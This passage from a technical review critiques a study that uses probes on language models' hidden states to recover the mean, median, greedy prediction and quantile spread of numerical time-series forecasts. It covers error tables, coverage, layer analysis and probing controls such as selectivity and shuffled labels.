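The narrow range is also a good test because nearly every answer between −1 and 1 begins with a 0 or a minus sign, so the next-token distribution at the comma reveals little beyond the sign. For numbers spread evenly over this range, knowing the sign would cut the squared error only from 0.33 to 0.083. The probe's error is 0.006, so it must be using something other than the next-token probabilities, which suggests that the hidden state holds more than those probabilities. The model may have already computed a centre, or the probe may have worked it out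 from traces of the input series, which the same 32,768 entries could also contain.

The result doesn't depend on the unusual design of the probe. The researchers also trained plain neural networks with a hidden layer of the same size, with and without logarithms:

| Target | Magnitude-factorised | Plain, raw values | Plain, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
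| Greedy prediction | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |

The new design cut the error by 33% to 42% compared with the better plain network. But it consists of two networks and has about twice as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting off the power of ten. A plain network on raw values still had an error of only 0.0092 for the mean, about a quarter of the error from using the series average. Piskorz and colleagues reasonably conclude that a probe may fail because of its design, even when the information is present. They compare the designs only on the narrowest range, although the case for splitting the number is strongest for the widest.

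Four other models gave similar results in the same range:

| Model | Mean | Median | Greedy prediction | Series average as a guess at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

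The Llama 3 models have tokens of up to three digits, which could have made the task trivial if the first token had held most of the number. For values below 1, though, the first token is only a 0 or a minus sign. The five models are small and date from 2023 to 2025. All but Phi belong to the Llama family or derive from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of models than agreement among five unrelated models would be.

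### Why the greedy prediction is harder to recover

For Llama-2-7B, the probe's error was 2.5 times as large for the greedy prediction as for the mean. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy prediction is harder to recover from the hidden state because it is a by-product of digit-by-digit decoding and not an explicit function of the predictive distribution.

The greedy prediction is a function of the distribution, so anyone who knew the probability of every string of digits could work it out without running the model. But a small change in the distribution can change the greedy prediction a lot. Suppose a model puts 51% of its probability near 0.2 and 49% near 0.7. The greedy prediction is about 0.2 and the mean is 0.445. If two percentage points move from the lower group to the upper one, the greedy prediction jumps to about 0.7, while the mean rises by only 0.01. In such cases,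 a probe trained with squared error will output a value somewhere in between, which matches neither possible greedy prediction.

The other four models support this explanation. In all four, the median's error is between 1.4 and 1.9 times the mean's, and the greedy prediction's error is higher still. If explicit functions of the distribution were easy to recover, the median should be as easy as the mean. The order of the errors is what one would expect if jumps are the problem, because the mean changes smoothly, while the median, like the greedy prediction, can jump across a gap between two groups of answers. In this example, the median jumps when the balance passes 50%.

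Part of the gap also comes from greedy predictions being generally more erratic. The series average is off by 0.065 for the greedy prediction and by 0.035 for the mean. As a share of these errors, the probe's error is 23% for the greedy prediction and 17% for the mean, which is a much smaller gap. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, since it affects the mean and the median but not the greedy prediction.

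The greedy prediction is the least useful of the three targets for forecasting, since forecasts are rarely scored as simply right or wrong. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM-2 models to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Averaging 16 samples, weighted toward the more probable ones, reduced the typical error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang and Narendran (2025) also recommend combining many sampled answers when a model must guess a quantity.

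### Forecasting accuracy and fidelity

Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probes with the value that actually came next in each series. This is a different test, because a probe can forecast well without being faithful to the model. These are the mean squared errors against the true next value, again for the range from −1 to 1:

| Target | Llama-2-7B's own statistic | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
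| Median | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |
| Greedy prediction | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |

For comparison, the error was 0.0717 for a Gaussian process fitted to each series, 0.0878 for the series average and 0.1226 for the last value. The probe for the mean predicted the next number about as accurately as averaging 20 to 25 samples from the model, and more accurately than averaging fewer. Gruver and colleagues normally draw about 20 samples, so the probe is a reasonable substitute for their method on data like these.

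The probe does not copy the model's mean exactly, and the two differ by 0.0061 in squared error. If these differences were unrelated to the model's own errors, the probe's forecasting error would be the model's 0.0555 plus 0.0061, or 0.0616. It was only 0.0562, so the probe must tend to differ from the model in the direction of the true value. Smoothing is a likely reason. When a model gives an odd answer to one series, a probe trained on thousands of series will predict something more typical, which is often better. The effect is clearer in the greedy results, where the probe forecast better than the predictions it was trained to copy.

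One can also estimate how many samples the probe is worth as a copy of the model's mean. If V is the average variance of the model's predictive distribution, then the average of N samples has a squared error of V/N as an estimate of the model's true mean. Its forecasting error is higher than that of a 100-sample average by

V × (1/N − 1/100)

The probe's forecasting error is higher by 0.0007 and matches that of averaging 20 to 25 samples, which implies that V, the variance of the model's distribution, is about 0.02. As an estimate of the model's mean, an average of three samples would then have a squared error of 0.02/3, or about 0.007, and an average of four would have 0.005. So the probe tracks the model's mean about as closely as three or four samples do, even though it forecasts as well as 20 to 25. This estimate is rough because it relies on a difference of 0.0007, but rounding alone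 could not explain the gap between three or four samples and 20 to 25. The probe's typical miss of 0.08 is a little over half the standard deviation of the model's distribution, which is about 0.14.

A network can predict numbers well from hidden states without being trained to match the model's own distribution. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) trained a small network to predict the true answers from the hidden states of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The network repeatedly attends to the states at all positions of the text and then outputs one number. On six datasets about sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, it was more accurate than both generating the answer as text and averaging over the model's output distribution. Hidden states evidently contain information about the right answer that the model does not fully use when it writes numbers. A probe trained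 to predict the model's mean could pick up some of this information, which would explain why its predictions tend to be more accurate than the model's when the two differ. Piskorz and colleagues do not report a probe trained on true values for comparison.

### Speed and cost

The practical attraction of a probe is that it needs only one run of the model. On an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and with series of 20 values, the probe took 0.034 seconds per median, including the run that produces the hidden states. Sampling took much longer:

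| Samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 3.28 |

Running the probe was about 47 times as fast as generating a single sample and 96 times as fast as generating 100 samples. A hundred samples take only twice as long as one because the processor generates them in parallel.

Drawing one sample takes surprisingly long. A number such as 0.4732 takes about seven tokens with the closing comma, and each token requires another run of the model. If no run takes longer than the first, generating the whole number should take about a quarter of a second. The sampling code may have had a large fixed overhead, or it may have generated more tokens than one number needs. A more efficient version would probably reduce the factor of 47 for a single sample to below ten.

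Piskorz and colleagues estimate that generating a five-digit number takes 70 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 34 million for one of the probe's statistics. These figures leave out reading the series, which both methods require. A series of 20 values at seven tokens each has 140 tokens, so reading it takes about 2 trillion operations at the paper's rate of 14 billion per token. Generating a single sample adds less than 4% to that, and generating 100 brings the total to about 9 trillion. Drawing 100 samples therefore takes four to five times as much computation as using the probe, while drawing one takes almost the same amount. Most of the time the probe saves comes from not having to generate tokens one after another.

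Preparing the probe also takes time. Its training targets come from the sampling it is meant to replace, with 100 samples for every training series. Generating the data took up to 10 hours per range, and training a probe took up to 4. The probe saves 1.8 seconds on each forecast that would otherwise use 20 samples, so it takes about 28,000 forecasts to make up for 14 hours of preparation. A user who switches to another model has to repeat the preparation, and the method can't be used with commercial models whose hidden states are not public.

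## Reading the spread of the next number from hidden states

Probes for the mean and the median might give a forecast of 12.3 but don't show whether 9 is also plausible, so Piskorz and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states to predict seven quantiles of the model's distribution: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. These quantiles give the interquartile range and three intervals around the median, which should contain 50%, 90% and 95% of the numbers the model would write.

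### The pinball loss

For each quantile, the probe has a classifier and a regressor, like the probe for the mean, but the regressor minimises the pinball loss that Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues used for prices, not squared error. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and a sample y, the loss is

τ · (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q

For the 95% quantile, a prediction of 10 has a loss of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 if the sample is 12, and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if the sample is 8. The loss for a prediction that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that few samples exceed.

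Suppose 8 of 100 samples are above the prediction. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit on each of those 8 samples, or 7.6 in total, and increases it by 0.05 per unit on each of the other 92, or 4.6 in total, so the overall loss falls. If only 3 samples are above, the reduction is 2.85 and the increase is 4.85, so the prediction should be lowered. The reduction and increase are equal, at 4.75 each, when exactly 5 samples are above.

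The probe learns from each of the model's 100 samples separately, so training doesn't require estimating quantiles from them first. This helps because the samples from a single series give only a rough estimate of its extreme quantiles, but the errors average out over thousands of series. It also means that if the hidden states don't distinguish two series, the probe will learn the quantiles of their pooled samples.

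The pinball loss scores each quantile separately, so on its own it doesn't stop the probe from placing the 25% quantile above the 75% quantile, which would give a negative IQR. Predicting all seven quantiles takes about 234 million arithmetic operations, which is negligible compared with the number needed to process the series.

### Coverage

To test the intervals, Piskorz and colleagues calculated the percentage of the model's 100 samples that fell inside each one, then averaged these percentages over the test series. Because they used the model's own samples and not the true next values, a good score means the probe's intervals match the model's predictions, even if the model is overconfident.

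| Range of values | Llama-2-7B, 50% interval | Llama-2-7B, 90% | Llama-2-7B, 95% | Llama-3-8B, 90% | Phi-3.5-mini, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 52.0 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| −10 to 10 | 52.7 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 91.8 | 89.3 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 51.4 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| −10,000 to 10,000 | 48.2 | 90.5 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 87.3 |

All of these are close to their targets. The standard errors are at most half a percentage point, so most of the small deviations are probably real. The Llama models' 90% and 95% intervals are slightly too wide. Phi's are slightly too narrow on the two widest ranges, where its 95% intervals cover 93.3% and 93.8%.

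However, a probe that predicts the same interval for every series can also reach 90% coverage. Suppose the model's distribution is normal and centred on 0 for every series, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The interval from −1.28 to 1.28 contains practically all the samples from the narrow distributions and 80% of those from the wide ones. The average coverage is 90%, although the interval is far too wide for half the series.

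Training with the pinball loss would also produce this interval if the hidden states contained no information about the series, because the 5% and 95% quantiles of the pooled samples are −1.28 and 1.28. The 50% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.15. It would cover 88% of the samples from the narrow distributions and 12% of those from the wide ones, so the average coverage would again be exactly right, at 50%. Good average coverage on data similar to the training data is therefore mainly evidence that the training worked.

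*Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a theoretical paper on prediction, distinguishes marginal coverage, an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each input. The fixed interval has perfect marginal coverage but poor conditional coverage. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose detecting the difference by training a classifier to predict, from the input, the probability that the outcome will fall inside the interval. If this classifier does better than one that always predicts 90%, coverage must vary from input to input.

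In the example, a classifier that distinguished the two kinds of series would output 100% for the narrow ones and 80% for the wide ones. Its average squared error would be 0.08, compared with 0.09 for a constant output of 90%. The difference of 0.01 is the average squared gap between actual and intended coverage, since coverage is off by 10 percentage points for both kinds of series.

Such a classifier is useful when each input has only one outcome. In the study by Piskorz and colleagues, each series has 100 samples, so one could calculate each series' coverage directly, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a 90% interval. A histogram would easily separate series with 80% coverage from series with 100%. The published figures are averages over whole datasets, so they can't show this difference.

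### Comparing the predicted and sampled IQR

The claim that hidden states encode the spread depends on whether the probe predicts a larger IQR for series where the model's samples have a larger IQR. A fixed interval can't do this, because its IQR is the same for every series. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression*, Piskorz and colleagues divided the predicted and sampled IQRs by the median and plotted them against each other. The points lie close to the diagonal, and the rank correlation reaches 0.90, where 1 would mean that the predictions put the series in exactly the right order.

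Dividing the IQR by the median keeps differences in scale from inflating the probe's correlation. When the data include numbers near 5 and numbers near 5,000, the larger numbers usually have larger IQRs. A probe that always predicted an IQR of 20% of the median would show a strong correlation without detecting how uncertain the model is about a particular series. After the division, its prediction is 0.2 for every series and the correlation disappears.

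But dividing two quantities by the same third quantity can make them look related when they are not. Suppose a probe predicts an IQR of 0.2 for every series. If one series has a median of 0.8 and a sampled IQR of 0.4, its predicted ratio of IQR to median is 0.25 and its sampled ratio is 0.5. If another has a median of 0.01 and a sampled IQR of 0.1, its predicted ratio is 20 and its sampled ratio is 10. Dividing by 0.01 makes both of the second series' ratios large, so the predicted ratios rank the two series correctly even though the probe predicted the same IQR for both.

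A rough calculation gives the size of this effect for values between −1 and 1. Suppose the medians lie evenly across the range and the sampled IQRs vary independently of them. The logarithm of the median's absolute value then has a variance of 1. The logarithm of the IQR might also have a variance of about 1, because the researchers stretched each curve by a random factor between 0 and 1, and that factor alone would produce as much if the model's spread were proportional to it. With the same predicted IQR for every series, the correlation between the logarithms of the two ratios would be

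√(1 / (1 + 1)) ≈ 0.71

The correlation is higher if more of the medians are close to zero. It would be 0.89 if the medians were evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. The actual medians have a variance of about 0.26, compared with 0.33 for an even distribution and 0.07 for a logarithmic one, so 0.71, the figure for an even distribution, is probably closer to the correct value. A correlation of 0.90 would then be evidence that the probe tracks the spread, but it should be compared with about 0.7 rather than with zero.

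Dividing the predicted IQR by the sampled IQR avoids the problem because the median cancels out. If the ratio is close to 1 for both the narrowest and the widest distributions, the probe must distinguish them. Comparing only series with similar medians would also work.

### Errors at each quantile

Piskorz and colleagues also report the mean absolute error between each predicted quantile and the same quantile of the 100 samples for Llama-2-7B. These errors don't involve dividing by the median.

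| Quantile | −1 to 1 | −10 to 10 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −10,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 3.12 | 111 | 843 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 2.16 | 62 | 380 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.45 | 15 | 120 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 12 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 14 | 119 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.91 | 46 | 483 |
| 97.5% | 0.60 | 3.26 | 116 | 1,172 |

The probe's errors grow steeply towards the tails. In the narrowest range, it misses the median by 0.05 and the outermost quantiles by about 0.6.

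Some of this error comes from the samples. For N draws from a distribution with density f at the quantile q, the standard error of the sampled quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ) / N) / f(q)

With 100 draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of a sampled quantile is 0.13 standard deviations for the median, 0.14 for the 25% quantile, 0.21 for the 5% quantile and 0.27 for the 2.5% quantile. So even a perfect probe would seem about twice as inaccurate at the 2.5% quantile as at the median. The sampled IQR has a standard error of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 12% of its value, so no probe could match it exactly.

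This noise is much too small to explain a twelvefold increase. Comparing the probe with averages of samples implied that the model's distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.14 in this range, so a standard error of 0.27 standard deviations is less than 0.04, while the probe's error is 0.58. Heavier tails would make the sampled quantiles noisier, because few samples fall there, but the gap is large.

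The quantile probe's errors are also large compared with the spread it is supposed to measure. If the model's distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 0.14, its 97.5% quantile is only 0.27 above the median. But 0.14 may be too low. The model's forecasts are typically off by 0.24, and if its distribution were that wide, the 97.5% quantile would be 0.46 above the median. A probe that always returned the median would therefore have an average error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 at the 97.5% quantile, less than the quantile probe's 0.60.

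The probe is trained to minimise the pinball loss, not this error. At the 97.5% quantile, that loss penalises a prediction that is too low 39 times as heavily as one that is too high. A probe that can't predict the spread precisely will therefore minimise its loss by predicting a value well above most of the samples. Its intervals will then be much too wide for many series and too narrow for some others, while the average coverage stays close to 95%. The large errors in the tails suggest that this happens, so coverage probably varies a good deal between series.

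A few series may instead account for most of the error. If a model occasionally misplaces a decimal point, the outermost sampled quantiles can be far from the rest of the distribution, and a few such series can raise the average error. The high rank correlation fits this explanation because it depends only on the order of the series, so a few very large errors would barely affect it. The median absolute error would help distinguish the two explanations.

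Errors at the quartiles matter most for the IQR. Between −1 and 1, the errors at the 25% and 75% quantiles are three times the error at the median, while between −10,000 and 10,000 they are only about 20% larger than at the median. In the smaller range, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.14 has its quartiles about 0.09 from the median, so an error of 0.15 is larger than that distance.

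Errors at the quartiles don't necessarily carry over to the IQR. If the probe places a whole distribution 100 too high, both quartiles are off by 100, but the distance between them is still correct. Such shifts would produce errors of nearly the same size at all three quantiles, as seen in the wide range, which is encouraging for the IQR there. In the narrowest range, shifts can't be the main cause of the errors, because the median is off by less than the quartiles. The evidence for an accurate IQR is therefore weaker in that range, even though the probe for the mean did so well there against simple baselines.

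The seven quantiles could also show whether the hidden state contains more than the distribution's centre and width. For a normal distribution, the median and the IQR determine all the other quantiles. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is 1.45 IQRs above the median. If the probe predicted the outer quantiles more accurately than this formula does from the probe's median and IQR, the hidden state would have to contain some information about the distribution's shape, such as a long tail on one side. Piskorz and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the probe's errors in the tails are large, so it remains unclear whether the hidden state contains this information.

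### Which layers contain the information

The main probes use the last 8 layers together. To find out where the information is, Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes on single layers, from layer 16 to layer 32.

The last layers were the most informative about the greedy prediction, although the differences between layers were small. This makes sense because the last layer's output determines the first token, and the greedy prediction begins with the most probable token. Information about the mean was less evenly distributed across layers and was concentrated around layer 30. The median followed a similar pattern.

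Information about the spread, measured by the correlation between the predicted and sampled IQR, varied less across layers than information about the median. Whatever the probe uses to estimate the spread is evidently present before the final layers. The tests start halfway through the network, so they don't show where this information first appears. If a probe on layer 2 worked equally well, the information would probably be a simple by-product of how the model processes the series rather than part of a nearly finished forecast.

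The layer where the information appears also limits how the model could use it. When the model writes later digits, each layer can draw on what the previous layer produced at the comma. Information that first appears after layer 30 can therefore influence those digits only through layers 31 and 32, while information about the spread that is available after layer 16 could influence them through the whole second half of the network. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information in those later layers.

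For all the targets, joining several layers worked better than using any single layer. Different layers might hold different parts of the summary, as in the small transformers of Shai, Marzen and colleagues, where a regression could recover the belief states only from all the layers together. Or each layer might hold a noisy version of the same information, and combining them reduces the noise. The improvement may also come from the probe having many more weights to fit, since the joined vector has eight times as many entries. Joining one layer's state with seven randomly transformed copies of itself would test this, because it would add the same number of entries but no information.

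### New lengths and real data

A probe that has learned something general about the model's hidden states should also work on unfamiliar series. Piskorz and colleagues first varied series length, training one probe on series of 3 to 40 values and another only on series of 10 to 20. They then tested both on shorter and longer series with values between −1 and 1. Both had reasonable coverage, but the probe trained on the narrower range was slightly further from the targets, especially at lengths far from its training lengths.

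This is weak evidence, because a fixed interval would pass the same test. Its coverage would change only if the model's samples were distributed differently for short and long series. Checking how well the predicted IQR matches the IQR of the samples at unfamiliar lengths would be more informative, particularly because a model tends to become less uncertain as it sees more of a regular series. A probe that tracks the spread should therefore predict narrower intervals for longer series.

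The tests on real data are harder. The researchers collected about 45,000 excerpts from 31 datasets in two public collections, Darts and Monash, including daily births in the United States and monthly numbers of airline passengers. They again drew 100 samples per excerpt from the model, and compared three ways of training a probe:

- on a random 80% of all excerpts, with the rest for testing;
- on 80% of the datasets, with the remaining datasets for testing, repeated five times so that every dataset was in the test set once;
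- only on the synthetic series.

The 90% intervals covered 88.5% of the samples with the random split, 82.1% on unseen datasets, and 67.7% with synthetic training data.

As with the synthetic data, the random split makes the test easier. The researchers cut up to 120 excerpts from each series, so 45,000 excerpts could come from fewer than 400 series. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression* reports that the other intervals were also close to their targets in this case, with the 50% intervals covering 48.8% and the 95% intervals covering 94.3%.

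Coverage is lower on unseen datasets, at 82.1%, but this result is stronger evidence that the probe uses information in the hidden states. When the test data resemble the training data, the pinball loss produces roughly the right average coverage even without any information about individual series. This doesn't hold for new datasets, because the samples range from thousandths to about ten trillion, and an interval fitted to one dataset would often contain none of the samples from another. To reach 82.1%, the probe must extract at least the approximate location of each forecast from the hidden states, though it could still set the width with a crude rule, such as a fixed percentage of the median.

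Average coverage of 82.1% could mean that most intervals are a little too narrow, or that most are fine and some miss completely. The other two levels help distinguish these cases. On unseen datasets, the 50% intervals covered 43.4% and the 95% intervals 89.4%. If every distribution were normal and every interval had 82% of the correct width, coverage at the three levels would be about 42%, 82% and 89%. If the intervals were perfect for 91% of the series and missed all the samples for the rest, it would be about 46%, 82% and 86%. The measured figures are closer to the first pattern, so the probe seems to be moderately overconfident on many series rather than completely wrong on a few.

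The probe trained on synthetic data did well on some real datasets and badly on others. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the size of the numbers. The probe's design supports this, because its classifier can choose only among powers of ten that occur in the training data, the largest of which is 10⁴. For a series in the millions, the probe would predict a value below 100,000 even if its scaled value were correct. We therefore can't tell from failures on such series whether the hidden states encode the spread of large numbers.

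Dividing each target by the last value of the series would remove this limit. If the last value were 5 million, the probe would predict a quantile of 1.02 instead of 5.1 million. This would also make it easier to compare the probe with simple rules for the width, although series that pass close to zero would need separate treatment. Repeating the test on the same 31 datasets could then show how much of the drop from 88.5% to 67.7% comes from the probe's output range and how much from differences in how the model represents uncertainty about synthetic and real series.

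## Whether the probe reads the model's uncertainty or computes it from the input

A language model's forecasts are usually more spread out when the input series is noisy, and the hidden state at the last comma contains information about that series. A probe could therefore estimate how noisy the series is and use that to predict the spread of the forecasts, even if the model had not yet computed anything about the spread. For example, a person could guess that the forecasts will vary more after "0.20, 0.85, 0.41, 0.66," than after "0.51, 0.52, 0.50, 0.51," without seeing any of them.

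### Estimating the spread from the series

The synthetic series of Piskorz and colleagues make such estimates fairly easy. The researchers scaled each curve after adding the noise. At the highest noise level, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.25 in a series scaled by 0.8 but 0.03 in one scaled by 0.1, and the jumps between neighbouring values are larger in the first series. Length is another clue, since a model is usually less certain about a shorter series.

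An estimate of uncertainty from the input needs more than the overall scatter of the values. The values of a noiseless sine wave vary widely, but a model that picks up the pattern can predict the next one closely. A good estimate therefore has to separate noise from pattern, as a Gaussian process does. Piskorz and colleagues fitted one to each series and used its mean as a competing forecast. The same fit gives a standard deviation, and multiplying that by 1.35 gives the IQR of a normal distribution, so they could have added a baseline for the spread with almost no extra work.

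The published paper compares the probes for the mean, the median and the greedy prediction with simple estimates from the input, but neither the main text nor the appendices do the same for the IQR or the outer quantiles. The omission is serious because the simple estimates did well. The series average alone explained most of the variation in the model's mean. If an estimate from the input came close to the probe's rank correlation of 0.90 for the IQR, that correlation would not be evidence that the hidden state holds the model's own spread.

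### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this problem affects probing in general. They define the aim of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which a hidden state R reduces the uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before one sees the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model computes R from the input X, and processing cannot add information, so

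I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

The two sides are equal if every input leads to a different hidden state, because R then identifies the input. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, and a hidden state has enough capacity to satisfy it. A series of 40 values between −1 and 1 with four decimals can be encoded in fewer than 600 bits, while a hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds about 65,000.

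Now let T be the IQR of the model's distribution. The same series always leads to the same distribution, so a state that identifies the series also determines the IQR. This would be true even in a network with random weights, provided it gave different series different states. Mutual information is as high when the state encodes the series only weakly as when a direction encodes the IQR directly, so it can't show whether the model has computed the IQR.

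Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. But they also conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about the network. For number series, a perfect probe would reveal how the model's spread depends on the input, which researchers can learn from the model's samples without examining its hidden states.

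Their experiments illustrate how much a probe can predict with little contribution from the network. They compared BERT, an early language model, with a table of fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT's hidden states gave more information about parts of speech than the word vectors in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, they gave at most 12% more.

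The objection is weaker for real probes, which are imperfect. A small network can't recompute the IQR exactly, because it would have to reproduce the computation of the model's remaining layers and every later digit step. It could still learn an approximate rule, such as "a noisier series gives a wider distribution". In practice, the two explanations are distinguished by how easily a probe can extract the IQR, but Pimentel and colleagues leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

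*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to distinguish reading from computing, which is to count the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the hidden states but only the sender has the labels. The probe needs fewer examples, and the message is shorter, if the state holds the IQR in a simple form than if the probe has to work it out from traces of the digits. Training the quantile probe on 500, 2,000 and 15,000 series would give a rough version of this measure, but Piskorz and colleagues don't report how accuracy depends on the number of training series.

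### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, another early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they gave every word a random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb and "run" as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

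| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 units learns random tags nearly as well, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

A similar control for numbers could assign a random "spread" to each possible two-digit ending of the last value, from 00 to 99. Every series whose last value ends in 37 might get 0.42, and every series ending in 38 might get 0.05. Suppose a nonlinear probe explains 90% of the variation in the real IQRs and 80% in the random spreads, while a linear probe explains 82% and 15%. The linear probe is less accurate on the real IQRs but far more selective, because the gap between its two scores is 67 points rather than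 10. Its result would therefore be better evidence that the hidden state holds the IQR in an accessible form.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks because the best possible solution to the random-tag task is a simple lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, and it isn't clear that this makes them better probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself.

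For number series, a greater weakness of random labels is that they don't test whether the probe computes the uncertainty from the input. A probe that calculated the IQR from the noise in the series would do well on real IQRs and badly on random ones. It would therefore have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, treats as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

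Shuffling the targets has the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts selectivity to numerical targets by training a second probe on shuffled targets and calculating

error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets / error on shuffled targets)

A probe trained on shuffled means can hardly do better than always guessing the average, so Piskorz and colleagues' mean probe would score about 98% in the narrowest range. But simply averaging the input series would score 86%.

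*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check linear probes that recover the difference between two numbers in a sequence. This guards against overfitting, a real risk when a probe has 4,096 inputs and 4,500 training examples. But a difference is a weighted sum of two numbers, so a linear probe could do the subtraction itself if the state held both numbers.

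A more useful version shuffles the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning help a model when inserted into another run. States from early positions helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

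Piskorz and colleagues could shuffle the IQRs among series with the same length, noise level and stretching factor, since they set all three themselves. A probe trained on the shuffled IQRs could still learn how the spread depends on those properties, so the real probe's advantage would show how much more the real probe detects. That advantage might still come from other properties of the input, such as the shape of the curve. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions leaked into training data, addresses this problem by requiring comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features.

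### The capacity of the study's probe

With 32,768 inputs and 512 hidden units, each component of the probe has about 17 million weights, or more than 1,000 for each training series in the narrowest range. Hewitt and Liang found that ten hidden units were enough to predict parts of speech and described probes with hundreds of units as needlessly large. Piskorz and colleagues used strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small and can make a probe more selective, so the number of weights overstates how flexible the probe is. They do not report a linear version of the probe.

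Such a layer could estimate a variance if it could read the values of the series from the hidden state. Computing the variance of 40 values takes 41 squares, one for each value and one for their mean, so 512 units allow about twelve per square. But it isn't clear that the state at the last comma holds the individual values. In the small transformers of Zhang and colleagues, probes recovered a summary of the earlier numbers accurately, but the numbers themselves only roughly.

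An intermediate possibility is that the model itself estimates how noisy the series is, and the probe converts that estimate into a spread. The probe would then rely on something the model computed, but that estimate would describe the input, not the model's answer. It would differ from the model's uncertainty whenever the model is uncertain for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar pattern.

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. A simple probe makes it easier to attribute success to the hidden state, while a powerful one is less likely to miss information. Piskorz and colleagues warn about weak probes, but a powerful probe can also mislead, because it can succeed even when the model has not computed the quantity. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how many tokens remain in an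 answer, uses only linear probes to prevent them from computing the target from weak features.

A linear probe would be more informative for the spread than for the mean. If the state holds the values of the series along separate directions, a linear probe can compute their mean but not their spread, which is a nonlinear function of the values. Recovering the IQR with a linear probe would suggest that the network had already done the nonlinear part of the calculation. This could still be a by-product of the architecture, so the same probe should be run on a copy of the model with random weights.

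### Controls that would separate the explanations

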